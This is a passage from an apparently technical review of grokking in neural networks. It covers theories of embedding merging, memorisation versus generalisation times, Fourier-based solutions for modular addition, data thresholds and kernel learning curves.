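| 4 | 0 | 71% | 61% |
| 10 | 0 | 89% | 73% |
| 100 | 0 | 99% | 91% |

About one pair in four fails to merge even when the embeddings learn ten times as fast as the head. But the formula applies only to a single pair. A class of ten items contains 45 pairs that share one head, and the theory does not describe how their outcomes combine.

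The equations also suggest why grokking lies next to memorisation. If C is exactly zero, the solution is

c² = c(0)²/(1 + 4η_A c(0)²t),

and the loss falls as the square of this expression. By the time the loss is down to 1% of its initial value, the embeddings are still 32% as far apart as they were at the start. A pair slightly on the merging side of the border therefore fits its target early and comes together much later. (This calculation is the reference's own.)

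Baek and colleagues call it memorisation when the head becomes flat. A head that ignores a difference between two embeddings can still generalise, as the transformer did with its disordered dimensions, but it may ignore the difference only where training required it. For example, if the training set compares both 1 and 4 with 7, the head can become flat between 1 and 4 for that comparison and still treat them differently when it compares them with 10. If the embeddings of 1 and 4 coincide, the head gives the same answer for both in every comparison.

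### The predicted border

The probability of merging depends on the learning rates only through their ratio. Multiplying both rates by ten therefore leaves it unchanged, so the border between generalisation and memorisation should have a slope of +1 when the two rates are plotted on logarithmic axes. Baek and colleagues trained networks on equality modulo 3, the ordering and the bipartite graph, and found the border in about the same place for all three. This fits the formula, which depends on the initial weights and learning rates but not on the task.

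However, the paper gives both the predicted and the observed slope as −1, and suggests as a rule of thumb that a network generalises if the product of the two learning rates stays below about 10⁻⁷. Neither matches the formula. With a rate of 10⁻³ for the embeddings and 10⁻⁴ for the head, the formula gives a 73% chance of merging. Swapping the rates lowers the chance to 14%, though their product is the same. If the measured slope is −1, the experiments contradict the theory.

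They also report that the border did not move when they changed the head's weight decay, and they take this as support for the theory because weight decay does not appear in the formula. But it is absent because the derivation leaves it out. The version by Liu and colleagues includes weight decay of strength γ, which adds −2η_Aγa to the equation for the slope. C then falls at the rate 2γa² instead of staying constant (the reference's own calculation), so a pair that would have merged may end with a flat head. By this reasoning, weight decay on the head should hinder generalisation, but the opposite happened in the transformer.

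### Arbitrary smooth networks

The two-particle theory starts from trainable embeddings, but most networks compute their representation from the input through many layers of weights. *When Representations Align* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2024) covers these networks by dividing them at an intermediate layer into an encoder, which produces the representation, and a head. It assumes only that both are smooth and flexible enough to approximate almost any function.

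Consider two inputs x₁ and x₂ with targets y₁ and y₂. If their representations are close together, both the encoder and the head are approximately linear between them. Van Rossem and Saxe's main assumption is that gradient descent acts directly on the slopes of these linear approximations, as if the slopes were the network's weights. The architecture affects the theory only through two effective learning rates, 1/τ_h for the encoder and 1/τ_y for the head, which they fit to the training run.

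They also assume that the representations move only straight towards or away from each other. Three numbers are then enough to describe the pair: the squared distance between the representations, |dh|²; the squared distance between the predictions, |dy|²; and an alignment term,

w = |dy|² − dy · (y₂ − y₁).

The distance between the representations changes according to

d|dh|²/dt = −(1/τ_h)|x₂ − x₁|² w.

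If the targets are the same, w equals |dy|², which cannot be negative, so the representations can only approach each other. If the targets differ and the predictions are still too close together, w is negative and the representations move apart.

Two further equations describe |dy|² and w, and together the three give the final distance:

|dh|² = ½A_high + √(¼A_high² + A_low²), where

A_high = |dh(0)|² − (τ_y/τ_h)|x₂ − x₁|² |dy(0)|²/|dh(0)|²,

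A_low = √(τ_y/τ_h) |x₂ − x₁| |y₂ − y₁|.

A_high depends on the random initial weights and dominates when those weights are large. When they are small, A_high nearly vanishes, and the final distance depends on how far apart the inputs and the targets are. These two cases resemble the lazy and rich regimes.

For two examples with the same target, A_low is zero. The representations then merge if A_high is negative, and otherwise |dh|² ends at A_high. This is the same condition as in the theory of Baek and colleagues. The ratio |dy(0)|²/|dh(0)|² is the squared slope of the head, and |dh(0)| is twice their c, so after converting the learning rates, A_high is C multiplied by a negative constant (this comparison is the reference's own).

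Van Rossem and Saxe tested the equations on networks trained on only two examples. The standard network had 20 layers of 500 units. Others had convolutional layers, skip connections, dropout, fewer layers, narrower layers or different nonlinear functions. With two fitted constants per network, the theory matched all three curves quite well. To check whether other equations with two fitted constants would match equally well, they altered the equations in four ways, and the fitting error rose from 0.92 to between 2.99 and 16.61.

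The predicted final distances were also roughly right on slightly larger tasks. In the XOR task, a network must output whether two bits differ. With small initial weights, the 20-layer network merged both pairs of inputs that share an answer, as predicted. A two-layer network merged only one pair, presumably because it is not flexible enough. For 100 handwritten digits, the predicted and measured distances had a correlation of 0.70, or 0.51 without pairs showing the same digit. The predictions had to be adjusted before this comparison, because distances calculated separately for each pair can be geometrically impossible together.

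The theory applies less widely than its assumptions suggest. In the 20-layer network, it was accurate only for representations in the second half of the layers. With Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, it predicted the final arrangement well but not the curves. This matters here because Liu and colleagues trained their embeddings with Adam.

Both of these pair theories describe two training examples, and whether their representations merge depends on the learning rates and the initial weights. Neither theory includes the training data fraction, the number of such pairs in a training set, or the number that must merge before a network can answer unseen examples, so neither can predict a critical training fraction.

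### How the number of examples can enter

*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2025) presents a later version of the theory, for networks that read sequences, which does include the amount of data. The task is streaming parity, in which the network reads zeros and ones and must output 1 if the number of ones so far is odd. A recurrent network does this by updating a vector, its hidden state, after every symbol. Van Rossem and Saxe trained such a network on all sequences of up to 10 symbols, and it then answered correctly on sequences of up to 10,000.

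This again happens because representations merge. If two sequences lead to the same hidden state, the network will treat them identically whatever symbols follow. Once enough states have merged, every new symbol leads back to an existing state. The network then works as a finite-state machine, so its behaviour is fixed for sequences of any length.

Two beginnings of a sequence can share many continuations in the training data. Let N be the number of continuations for which the training set contains both complete sequences. The theory gives each continuation its own output map, which receives only 1/N of the average loss and so learns N times more slowly. The pull on the two shared hidden states is averaged over all the continuations, so it does not weaken. This multiplies the term that favours merging in the formula for A_high by N. In the earlier example with equal starting values, the embeddings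 had to learn more than twice as fast as the head. With N shared continuations, this threshold falls to 2/N times as fast.

More data thus has the same effect as a slower head. This may also explain why the transformers in Chang et al. needed several shared contexts before they treated two parts as equivalent.

From this, van Rossem and Saxe derive a rough condition for merging. The two beginnings must have the same targets after every shared continuation, and

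K < N · G^(n−m).

Here K is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture, and G is the average factor by which one update of the untrained network multiplies the distance between two states. G is below 1 when the initial weights are small. The shorter beginning has length m, and the shortest continuation has length n. Merging therefore requires enough data and small enough initial weights.

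The experiments showed such a border. They varied the size of the training set and the scale of the initial weights, then tested each network on 30 sequences of 100 symbols. Every network fitted its training set. Accuracy on the long sequences jumped from 50% (chance level) to 100% once the training set was large enough and the initial weights small enough. The condition explains why a border exists, but it can't be used to predict where the border lies because K is unknown. N is the number of shared continuations, not a fraction of all possible examples, since this task has infinitely many.

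Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks. Van Rossem and Saxe report that all 103,460 pairs of states that merged agreed on every possible future output. In the parity task, this follows from fitting the training set, because merged states give the same output, and two sequences with the same parity still have the same parity after any continuation. They also found similar results on tasks generated from random finite-state machines, where states with the same output can have different future outputs.

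It is also unclear how far this carries over to the arithmetic tasks. A transformer trained on modular subtraction showed no clear merging of its hidden representations. A similar pattern appeared only in the attention matrix, which determines how much each position draws on the others.

### Two training clocks

The pair theories compare learning rates, whereas Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory*, compare how long fitting and simplifying take. Their "classifier clock" is the time until the training loss falls below a target ε. Their "representation clock" is the time until a measure of the learned map's complexity comes within a target distance of its final value. They prove results about both clocks for deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix.

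For the classifier clock, they assume that from some time t₀ on, the score of the right answer exceeds each wrong one by at least γ₀ + ν(t − t₀). With k possible answers, the loss is then at most (k − 1)e^(−γ₀ − ν(t − t₀)), and the time needed to reach ε is at most

t₀ + (1/ν) ln[(k − 1)e^(−γ₀)/ε].

Each tenfold reduction in the loss therefore takes at most another 2.3/ν units of time. The representation simplifies more slowly. Weight decay on every layer favours maps that use few directions, but under the assumed conditions on late training, the remaining complexity falls only as a power of time. If it fell as 1/t, each tenfold reduction would take ten times as long as the one before.

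The contrast depends heavily on the assumption that the scores grow steadily. When plain gradient descent trains on a single example with two possible answers, the right answer's score leads by some amount z. Once z is large, the loss is about e^(−z) and z grows at a rate proportional to e^(−z). So z grows only as ln t, the loss falls as 1/t, and the classifier clock is polynomial too. Weight decay also keeps the weights bounded, so the lead cannot grow forever. The result can therefore describe only a limited stretch of training. Tan and colleagues present their experiments on modular addition with nonlinear networks as qualitative support rather than as a test of the rates. Their clocks, like the pair theories, do not include the training fraction.

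### Memorisation and generalisation times

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measured the two competing times in separate runs. For the generalisation time, they trained small transformers on division modulo a prime p, with half of the table as training data, and counted the epochs (passes through the training set) needed to reach 99% validation accuracy. For the memorisation time, they trained the same networks on the same number of examples with random answers, which can only be memorised, and counted the epochs needed to reach 99% training accuracy.

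Small networks generalised before they could have memorised, and they showed no delay, even when they had enough capacity to store the whole training set. Song and Ye estimate this capacity at about 0.785 bits per weight. Larger networks took less time both to generalise and to memorise, but memorisation time fell faster, so beyond some size memorisation came first. All ten runs began to show a delay near this size. Across ten primes between 97 and 139, the size at which the two times crossed had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which the delay began, though the delay typically began at a size 32% below the crossing.

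They count any positive delay as grokking, even one epoch, so many of these runs could count as comprehension under Liu and colleagues' scheme. A network may also memorise some examples while learning division, so the generalisation time does not measure generalisation alone.

For a network with P weights, Song and Ye fitted the times, in epochs, with

T_gen ≈ 8.02 × 10⁸ × p^(−0.452) × P^(−1.11),

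T_mem ≈ 2.94 × e^(15.5f),

where f is the number of bits in the training answers divided by the network's estimated capacity. For p = 113 and 200,000 weights, these formulas give about 120 epochs to generalise and 210 to memorise, so there should be no delay. With 400,000 weights they give about 57 epochs to generalise and 25 to memorise, and the network should grok. (The reference calculated these examples from the fitted formulas.)

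Larger primes give larger tables, which take longer to memorise. According to the fitted formulas, the two curves no longer cross above p ≈ 168 (95% interval 149 to 193), so no network size should grok consistently beyond that point. In further experiments, the range of sizes with consistent grokking did shrink as p grew. Song and Ye still found five cases above the predicted limit, at p = 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199.

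The formulas also suggest why small training sets produce long delays. Memorisation time depends on the data only through f, so halving the training set has the same effect on it as doubling the network. In the example with 200,000 weights, halving the training set would cut memorisation time from about 210 epochs to 25. Generalisation takes longer with less data, as Power and colleagues found, which lengthens the delay further. Song and Ye kept the training fraction at one half in their main experiments. In additional runs at other fractions, they also found a link between the onset of grokking and the crossing, but the offset between the two varied from setting to setting, so the crossing has to be calibrated before it can predict the onset in a new setting.

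## The data threshold in modular addition

The experiments on memorisation and delay mostly use arithmetic that wraps round at some number p, but the critical training fraction of 0.4 comes from equations for ordinary addition. On a cycle, those equations would make all the embeddings coincide, by the earlier argument about equal gaps. An account of how much data modular addition needs must therefore start from a different kind of representation, or compare whole networks without singling out the representation.

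### Why parallelograms fail on a cycle

The collapse extends from cycles to every finite commutative group. If E_i + E_j depended only on the answer i + j, the pairs (i, j) and (i + j, 0) would give

E_i + E_j = E_{i+j} + E_0,

where 0 is the identity. Writing F_k for E_k − E_0 turns this into F_i + F_j = F_{i+j}. Adding up some number m of copies of k leads back to 0, so mF_k = F_0 = 0, and every embedding equals E_0.

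It doesn't take the full table to cause the collapse. For p = 3, the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 2) share the answer 0, and (1, 1) and (0, 2) share the answer 2. An injective head would require

2E_0 = E_1 + E_2 and 2E_1 = E_0 + E_2.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 3E_0 = 3E_1, and E_2 must then equal both E_0 and E_1. The head would receive the same vector for all four examples but would have to output 0 for some and 2 for others. So no network that adds its embeddings and has an injective head can fit all four.

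### Circles

Trained networks solve the problem by placing the symbols on circles. In the simplest case, the embedding of k is the point at angle 2πk/p:

E_k = (cos(2πk/p), sin(2πk/p)).

The sum of two such embeddings is

E_i + E_j = 2cos(π(i − j)/p) × (cos(π(i + j)/p), sin(π(i + j)/p)).

The bracket is a point on the unit circle whose angle depends only on i + j. The factor in front changes the length and, if negative, reverses the direction. Increasing i + j by p also reverses the direction. All pairs with the same answer therefore lie on one line through the centre, and each answer has its own line.

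For p = 5, the pairs (0, 0), (1, 4) and (2, 3) have the answer 0. Their sums lie on the horizontal axis at 2, 0.62 and −1.62. The sums for (0, 0) and (2, 3) are 3.6 apart, while the sum for (0, 1), whose answer is 1, is only 1.2 from the sum for (0, 0). Grouping sums by ordinary distance would therefore put (0, 0) with (0, 1) rather than (2, 3). A head that divides the plane into slices, like the one Liu and colleagues saw, avoids this error if it gives opposite slices the same answer.

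A transformer can go a step further, because its middle layers can multiply. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, describe the method that Neel Nanda and colleagues had found in a trained transformer. The embeddings supply sines and cosines, and the network combines them with identities such as

cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb).

The result depends only on a + b modulo p, so pairs with the same answer coincide at this later point in the network. The score for a candidate answer c is a sum of terms cos(ω(a + b − c)) over a few frequencies ω = 2πk/p. Every term equals 1 when c is the right answer. With p = 113 and only the frequency k = 1, the neighbouring answers would score 0.998, only slightly below the right answer's 1. With several frequencies, a wrong answer is unlikely to score close to 1 at all of them.

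*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) calls the evidence for this method strong. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) mentions a newer claim that transformers and multilayer perceptrons both use an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers.

### How the waves form

In *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, Tian (2025) derives these sine and cosine waves from the training process. The network has one hidden layer. Each hidden unit has a weight u_a for every possible first symbol and v_b for every possible second symbol, and outputs (u_a + v_b)². The sum inside the square is again a sum of embeddings, with a separate table for each position. Squaring suits the circle because a vector and its opposite give the same result. The head takes weighted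 sums of the hidden outputs, and training minimises the squared error with weight decay of strength η.

At first, only the head changes much. The hidden units still have nearly random weights, but with enough of them the head can fit the training pairs anyway, so the network memorises. Meanwhile, the error signal that reaches the hidden units acquires structure. Let F be the table of hidden outputs, with one row per training example, and let Y be the table of correct answers, both with their column averages removed. If the head starts near zero, the signal after a short time t is approximately

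t Y Yᵀ F.

Multiplying by Yᵀ adds up each unit's outputs over all training examples with the same answer, and multiplying by Y passes the total back to each of those examples. The signal therefore pushes a unit to respond similarly to pairs that share an answer. The spring model of Liu and colleagues has a similar attraction but keeps the head fixed, whereas here the signal arises because the head learns.

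The signal persists after the head has fitted the training set because weight decay prevents a perfect fit. The remaining error produces a signal proportional to η Y Yᵀ F if the hidden layer is wide, its weights are still random and η is small. In an experiment with p = 71 and 40% of the table, networks generalised late with η = 0.0002 and did not generalise without weight decay. If the hidden layer is infinitely wide, the signal vanishes and the features never change.

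In the pair theories, a fast head is mainly a danger, since it can remove the error before the embeddings have moved. In Tian's theory, the hidden units receive no useful signal until the head has learned something. Setting the head's initial weights to zero removes the noise from the early signal. This made learning faster, by up to a factor of ten in networks with several layers and little data.

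Because the signal to each unit depends only on that unit's own outputs, the units at first learn independently. Each one climbs an energy function:

ℰ = ½ × (sum over answers c of T_c²),

where T_c is the unit's total output over the training examples with answer c, after subtracting its average output from each example. A unit has high energy if its total output differs greatly from answer to answer. Weight decay limits the size of its weights, and Tian represents this by fixing their length at 1.

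Expanding the square into u_a² + v_b² + 2u_a v_b shows which weights maximise the energy. In the full table, each symbol occurs exactly once per answer in each position, so u_a² and v_b² add the same amount to every total, and only the product 2u_a v_b makes the totals differ between answers. A unit that output u_a + v_b would have no such product, and so no energy to increase. If u and v are waves of the same frequency, the totals also form a wave of that frequency. A unit that divides its weight equally between two frequencies has half the energy of a unit with one. For odd p, Tian proves that every local maximum has a single frequency.

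Units with different random weights reach different frequencies. Later, they begin to interact. Units with similar outputs push each other apart, and once the network has learned some frequencies, the energy has maxima only at the missing ones. Tian shows that 2p − 2 suitable units are enough to reproduce the whole table, though the proof uses complex numbers as weights. For p = 71 that is 140 units, compared with 5,041 if each unit memorised one pair. (The table now has p² entries, since these studies count (a, b) and (b, a) separately.)

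### How much data keeps the useful maxima

With only part of the table, the terms u_a² and v_b² no longer cancel exactly, and the energy changes shape. Tian's sample theorem gives a number of examples at which the useful maxima survive. For a group with M elements, they do so with probability at least 1 − δ if the training set contains at least

constant × d² M log(M/δ)

pairs drawn uniformly at random. Here d is the size of the matrices needed to express the feature, which is 1 for modular addition and other commutative groups. Order M log M of the M² pairs is therefore enough, and the necessary share of the table falls roughly as (log M)/M.

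The theorem assumes that hidden outputs are squared. It predicts how the threshold changes with M but not the threshold's value, because it does not specify the constant. It shows only that the maxima still exist, and training may end up elsewhere. It also does not rule out that fewer examples would be enough.

A simple count does show that this network can't do with much less. Because each position has its own weights, every symbol must appear in both positions in the training set. In n random pairs, a given symbol is missing from a given position with probability about e^(−n/M), so the expected number of gaps is 2M e^(−n/M). This drops below one only at about M ln(2M) pairs, which also grows as M log M. For M = 127 it comes to about 700 pairs, or 4.4% of the table. (This count is the reference's own.)

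Tian measured the boundary for cyclic groups of prime and composite size and for products of cyclic groups, with 20 random seeds. The fraction of the table needed for high test accuracy fell as the group grew and closely followed the predicted curve.

The data threshold can also depend on the learning rate. With p = 127 and 20% of the table used for training, which is close to the threshold, the Adam optimiser found single-frequency waves, which generalise, at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002. At 0.005 it found solutions that had much higher energy but did not generalise. With so few examples, the energy has maxima of both kinds, and the highest ones do not generalise. Tian argues that small steps keep a unit close to the generalising maximum it first approaches, while large steps can carry it away.

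### Fixed features and small weights

In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) study what the same type of network, with one hidden layer and squared outputs, can learn before its features change and how much data it needs afterwards. In the lazy regime, the network behaves like a kernel method. It predicts the output for a new input from a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs, using a measure of similarity (the kernel) that is fixed before training.

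They prove that such a method needs a constant fraction of the table, however large p is. With fewer examples, its expected squared loss is at least half that of a predictor that always outputs zero. The proof relies on the symbols being arbitrary labels. Renaming the inputs and answers at random would leave the table exactly as hard to learn by gradient descent from random weights. A fixed kernel must therefore perform equally well, on average, on every renamed version.

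Counting dimensions roughly shows why this is impossible with little data (this sketch is the reference's simplification). We can represent the table as p³ triples (a, b, c), each marked as correct or incorrect. After training on n triples, a method can only predict combinations of n fixed functions. The renamed tables point in all directions of a space with (p − 1)³ dimensions, and n functions can cover at most a fraction n/(p − 1)³ of it on average. A method that has seen a tenth of the triples can therefore explain at most about a tenth of the variation.

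This bound applies to squared loss, which can stay high even at perfect accuracy. A network that outputs 0.01 for the right answer and 0 for all others makes no mistakes, but its squared loss is 98% of that of a network that always outputs 0. Mohamadi and colleagues conjecture that a similar limit holds for accuracy but do not prove it.

They prove a much better result for networks whose features can change, provided the largest individual weight stays small. When the network judges triples, about p² of the p³ triples are enough, apart from logarithmic factors. When it chooses among p answers, about p^(5/3) of the p² pairs are enough, so the required fraction falls as p^(−1/3). This second result also requires the right answer's score to exceed every other score by a large margin relative to the size of the weights.

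Mohamadi and colleagues showed that such networks exist by building one by hand from sine and cosine waves. It has 8p hidden units, and no weight exceeds 1 for any p. They did not prove that gradient descent finds a network of this kind, but in their experiments with a very small penalty on the largest weight, that weight did not grow with p. They also found that the features changed mostly after the network had fitted its training set.

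The architecture can lower the requirement further. Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, replace the usual nonlinear function with a sine, which allows a network with only two hidden units to add exactly modulo p. When the number of units is small and fixed, any such network that fits a training set of about p examples, up to logarithmic factors, will generalise. They also prove that any learner that treats the answers as arbitrary labels, as ordinary gradient descent with a randomly initialised head does, needs at least order p examples to generalise.

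Counting bits gives a similar minimum. For p = 97, specifying one ordering of the input symbols and another of the answers takes about 1,000 bits, and each example provides at most log₂ 97 ≈ 6.6 bits. A learner with modular addition built in, but no information about which symbol stands for which number, would therefore need at least about 150 examples, or 1.6% of the table (again this reference report's own estimate). Standard networks need far more, so the inductive gap for this task is large.

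The results predict different rates at which the required fraction falls as the table grows.

| Result | Status | Required fraction of the table | Change from p = 100 to p = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed features (Mohamadi and colleagues) | Necessary for low squared loss | Constant | None |
| Small weights and large margin (Mohamadi and colleagues) | Sufficient for accuracy | p^(−1/3) | 2.2 times smaller |
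| Useful maxima survive (Tian) | Sufficient for the maxima to exist | (log p)/p | 6.7 times smaller |
| Few sine units (Huang and Li) | Sufficient, up to logarithms | 1/p | About 10 times smaller |
| Any learner without knowledge of the answer labels (Huang and Li) | Necessary | 1/p | 10 times smaller |

Experiments support the claim that the fraction of examples needed falls as p grows, as *Grokking modular arithmetic* had already reported, but the rates differ. Tian's measurements follow (log p)/p, while Mohamadi and colleagues report support for p^(5/3) examples. The two claims are compatible if p^(5/3) examples are more than the network needs. The studies also used different losses and optimisers, which may affect the rate.

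### The cost of memorising

Varma and colleagues explain the threshold by comparing two circuits, their term for complete ways of producing the answers, rather than by dividing the network into a representation and a head. A memorising circuit stores the training examples, and a generalising circuit computes the sum. Both can fit the training set, and a network can contain a mixture of the two.

The comparison depends on each circuit's efficiency, meaning how large its scores for the right answers are for a given weight norm. Raising these scores reduces the cross-entropy loss even after every training answer is right, while weight decay penalises larger weights. Training therefore shifts weight towards the more efficient circuit. If the generalising circuit is more efficient but slower to learn, the network first memorises and later generalises.

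A memorising circuit must store every new example, so it needs more weight as the training set grows, while a generalising circuit already gives the right answer for the new example and needs no change. The two are equally efficient at some critical dataset size. Below that size, weight decay favours memorisation, however long the training lasts.

Varma and colleagues tested this on a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113, a table of 12,769 pairs. They trained networks on random answers to measure memorisation alone. To measure generalisation alone, they trained networks on large parts of the real table and kept those in which at least 95% of the output came from the expected waves. For a given score, the weight norm rose with the amount of data in the memorising networks but not in the generalising ones. Both norms varied considerably between random seeds, so the critical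 size also varies from run to run.

The theory also predicts that the strength of weight decay should not change the critical size, because it appears on both sides of the comparison. It does affect how quickly weight moves from one circuit to the other.

### Retraining on less data

If memorisation is more efficient below the critical size, then a network that has already generalised should stop generalising when training continues on a small enough part of the table. Varma and colleagues call this "ungrokking". They trained networks on the full table until they answered every pair correctly, then continued training on subsets of 390 to 1,494 pairs (3% to 12% of the table).

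Accuracy on the removed pairs stayed high for the larger subsets and fell almost to zero for the smallest, with a sharp transition in between. Even on the smallest subsets, the networks still answered their training pairs correctly. The curves for different strengths of weight decay were almost identical, as predicted. Networks trained on nine other tasks, including permutations, also lost accuracy when the subset was small enough, and in most of these tasks the transition did not depend on weight decay either.

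The theory of parallelograms does not explain this loss. A network with the right structure fits every subset of the table, so the training examples alone do not move its embeddings away from that structure. Weight decay does if there is a solution with a smaller weight norm. Tian offers another explanation, in which the useful maxima of the energy disappear when there are too few data. But the energy function describes hidden units that start from random weights and do not yet interact, and a network that has already generalised is far from that state.

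The threshold also depends on where training starts. From random weights, one run with about 2,000 pairs reached an accuracy of roughly 70%. Networks that had first learned the full table kept this accuracy with only 800 to 1,000 pairs. Networks trained from random weights also had a higher training loss, which shows that they had settled on, or were still stuck at, a worse solution. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification. Tian's account, in which useful and useless maxima coexist, fits this observation better than a comparison of efficiency alone.

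Near the critical size, a network might also end up with a mixture of both circuits and answer only some unseen pairs correctly. To look for this, Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from random weights on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs. At least six ended with intermediate accuracy. Many others had intermediate accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully, so some of the final mixtures may also have been temporary.

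### The effect of weight decay

The strength of weight decay does not appear in Tian's sample theorem either. Stronger decay increases the late signal to the hidden units, so it should shorten the delay without changing how many examples are needed to keep the useful maxima. Mohamadi and colleagues need only a very small penalty, enough to move the network out of the lazy regime. In all three accounts, then, weight decay can change the time to generalisation, as in the delay law based on the weight norm, without changing the amount of data required.

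This can hold only over a limited range. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained networks on 20% of the table for p = 97 and found that weight decay could be too weak or too strong for generalisation. In one setting, none of five four-layer networks generalised within 400,000 steps. With a quarter of the weight decay, all five did, after a mean delay of 45,600 steps. The second setting also had wider layers and a higher learning rate, so weight decay may not be the only cause. They believe that the stronger decay prevented the first networks from fitting their training set. If so, the comparison of efficiency does not apply, because it assumes that both circuits fit the data.

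The amount of data also changes which settings work. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, varied the learning rate and weight decay much as Liu and colleagues had done, but repeated the sweep with increasing amounts of data. (The first author is Yongding Tian, not Yuandong Tian, who wrote the energy theory.) The task was to compute x^y modulo 1997 for x and y below some limit. As they raised the limit from 97 to 1997, memorisation became rarer and finally disappeared, while comprehension appeared and became more common. At the higher limits, the model could not fit the data at all under many settings. They observed no grokking in this sweep, so it shows only how data affects the borders between the other phases.

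Varma and colleagues regard the main gap in their explanation as the fact that grokking can occur without weight decay, as Power and colleagues had observed. They suggest that gradient descent may also favour efficient circuits, but did not test this.

### The effect of training time

The accounts differ more about what longer training can achieve. In the efficiency theory, a network will eventually generalise if its training set is above the critical size, but not if it is below. In Tian's theory, a network can remain at a useless maximum even when useful ones exist. For Mohamadi and colleagues, longer training matters because the network moves from fixed features, which need a constant fraction of the addition table, to features that need a smaller fraction.

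A fixed limit on training time can make any of these thresholds look higher than it is. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, place the critical threshold at 25% of the table and describe generalisation below it as impossible. Their transformer, trained from random weights on 20% of the table for p = 107, did not generalise within 30,000 iterations, but their runs may have been too short. All ten networks in Manir and Rupa's comparison of architectures generalised with 20% of the table for p = 97, taking between 32,000 and 80,000 steps. The step counts aren't directly comparable, because Singh and colleagues used a loss function that speeds up grokking.

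One network that Varma and colleagues trained on 12% of the table for p = 113 reached 55% accuracy after about 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million before it generalised fully. They picked this run as an illustration, so it isn't typical, but it rules out 25% as a general limit for transformers. The random seed also affects whether and when a network generalises. With the same settings and the same 20% of the table, four of Manir and Rupa's two-layer networks took between 22,000 and 212,000 steps to generalise, and a fifth did not generalise within 400,000.

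Singh and colleagues also made their networks generalise with 20% of the table by using a teacher. They first trained a transformer on addition modulo 113 until it generalised, then trained a new network partly to match the teacher's output probabilities. The new network generalised quickly, even without weight decay and while its weight norm was rising. This shows that 20% of the pairs can be enough for a network to generalise, and that the norm doesn't have to fall. It is weaker evidence about the critical size for ordinary training, because a list of probabilities contains much more information than a single right answer and would also give a memorising circuit more to store.

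### Which pairs the network sees

The thresholds so far assume that the training pairs are a random sample. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues varied how the pairs were chosen while keeping their number fixed, training a two-layer transformer on half the table for p = 97. With a random split, the network generalised late. When they always put (a, b) and (b, a) on the same side of the split, validation accuracy stayed low in all ten runs. Late generalisation gradually returned as they allowed more of these mirrored pairs to fall on different sides. Whether a network generalises in a given training run evidently depends on more than the number of examples.

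A random half of the table contains about 74% of the distinct pairs in at least one order, whereas a paired half contains only 50%. (These shares and the comparisons that follow are this reference's own.) Varma and colleagues note that networks can memorise in a way that gives (a, b) and (b, a) the same answer. A circuit that does this would have to store about 2,400 facts with the paired split and 3,500 with the random one, so memorisation is more efficient with the paired split. The efficiency theory therefore correctly predicts that the paired split makes generalisation harder.

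It doesn't explain why generalisation failed altogether. Manir and Rupa's random 20% of the same table contained only about 36% of the distinct pairs, yet all ten networks in their comparison generalised. The 2,400 facts are also more than the roughly 1,500 to 2,000 examples from which Varma and colleagues' networks could generalise on a larger table. Tian's sample theorem does not cover the paired split, because it assumes that pairs are drawn independently. Longer runs with the paired split, under several strengths of weight decay, would show whether the split prevents generalisation or only delays it.

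## Fitting a head to a fixed representation

In modular addition, the network learns both its features and its head from the same training pairs, so the data threshold depends on how both are learned. Other theories hold the representation fixed, fit only the head to P labelled examples, and calculate how the test error falls as P grows.

### Equally strong features

Suppose that each input is represented by N uncorrelated features with equal variance. The right answer is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights and no noise. The head is linear and uses the smallest weights that fit the training examples exactly, which are the weights that gradient descent finds if it starts from zero.

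Each example gives one linear equation for the weights. After P examples, the head knows the part of the true weight vector that lies along the P directions it has seen, and it sets the rest to zero. P random directions capture, on average, a share P/N of the vector's squared length. Relative to a head that always outputs zero, the expected squared error is therefore

E = 1 − P/N.

The error falls linearly with the number of training examples P and reaches zero when P equals the number of features N, because there are then as many equations as unknowns. If training compresses 100 features into 10 and the target depends only on those 10, the head needs 10 examples instead of 100 to reach zero error, and 9 instead of 90 to reach 10% of the initial error.

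The addition table for p = 10 (the reference's own example) shows a similar reduction in the number of examples needed if the answers are ordinary numbers instead of arbitrary labels. If every symbol has its own coordinate, a linear head must learn ten values, which takes at least ten examples. If the embeddings are evenly spaced along a line, the head only has to learn a slope and an offset, and any two examples with different sums determine both.

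Noise in the training answers changes the curve. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Spectral bias and task-model alignment explain generalization in kernel regression*, give the error for large N. With α = P/N and noise of variance σ², measured relative to the target's variance, it is

E = 1 − α + σ²α/(1 − α) if α < 1,

E = σ²/(α − 1) if α > 1.

For 100 features and σ² = 0.1, the error is 60% with 50 examples, 100% with 90 and 10% with 200. When the numbers of examples and features are close, the head has barely enough freedom to fit every example, including its noise, and needs very large weights to do so. At its best strength, a penalty on large weights, called a ridge, removes most of this peak, lowering the error with 90 examples to about 32%.

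Compression helps only if the remaining features can express the target. Any part they cannot express acts as noise while the head is learning, and it remains as error however many examples the head is trained on.

### Strong and weak features

Most representations vary much more in some directions than in others. Canatar and colleagues derived a learning curve for this general case, using a method from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous. They studied kernel regression, which is equivalent to fitting a linear head with a ridge penalty to fixed features. The kernel is the dot product of two inputs' feature vectors.

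The theory breaks the representation down into uncorrelated modes, which are closely related to principal components. The eigenvalue η_ρ is the average squared size of the representation along mode ρ. Let t_ρ be the share of the target's variance that lies in that mode. With a ridge of strength λ, the head learns on average a share

L_ρ = Pη_ρ/(κ + Pη_ρ)

of the target's coefficient in mode ρ, where κ solves

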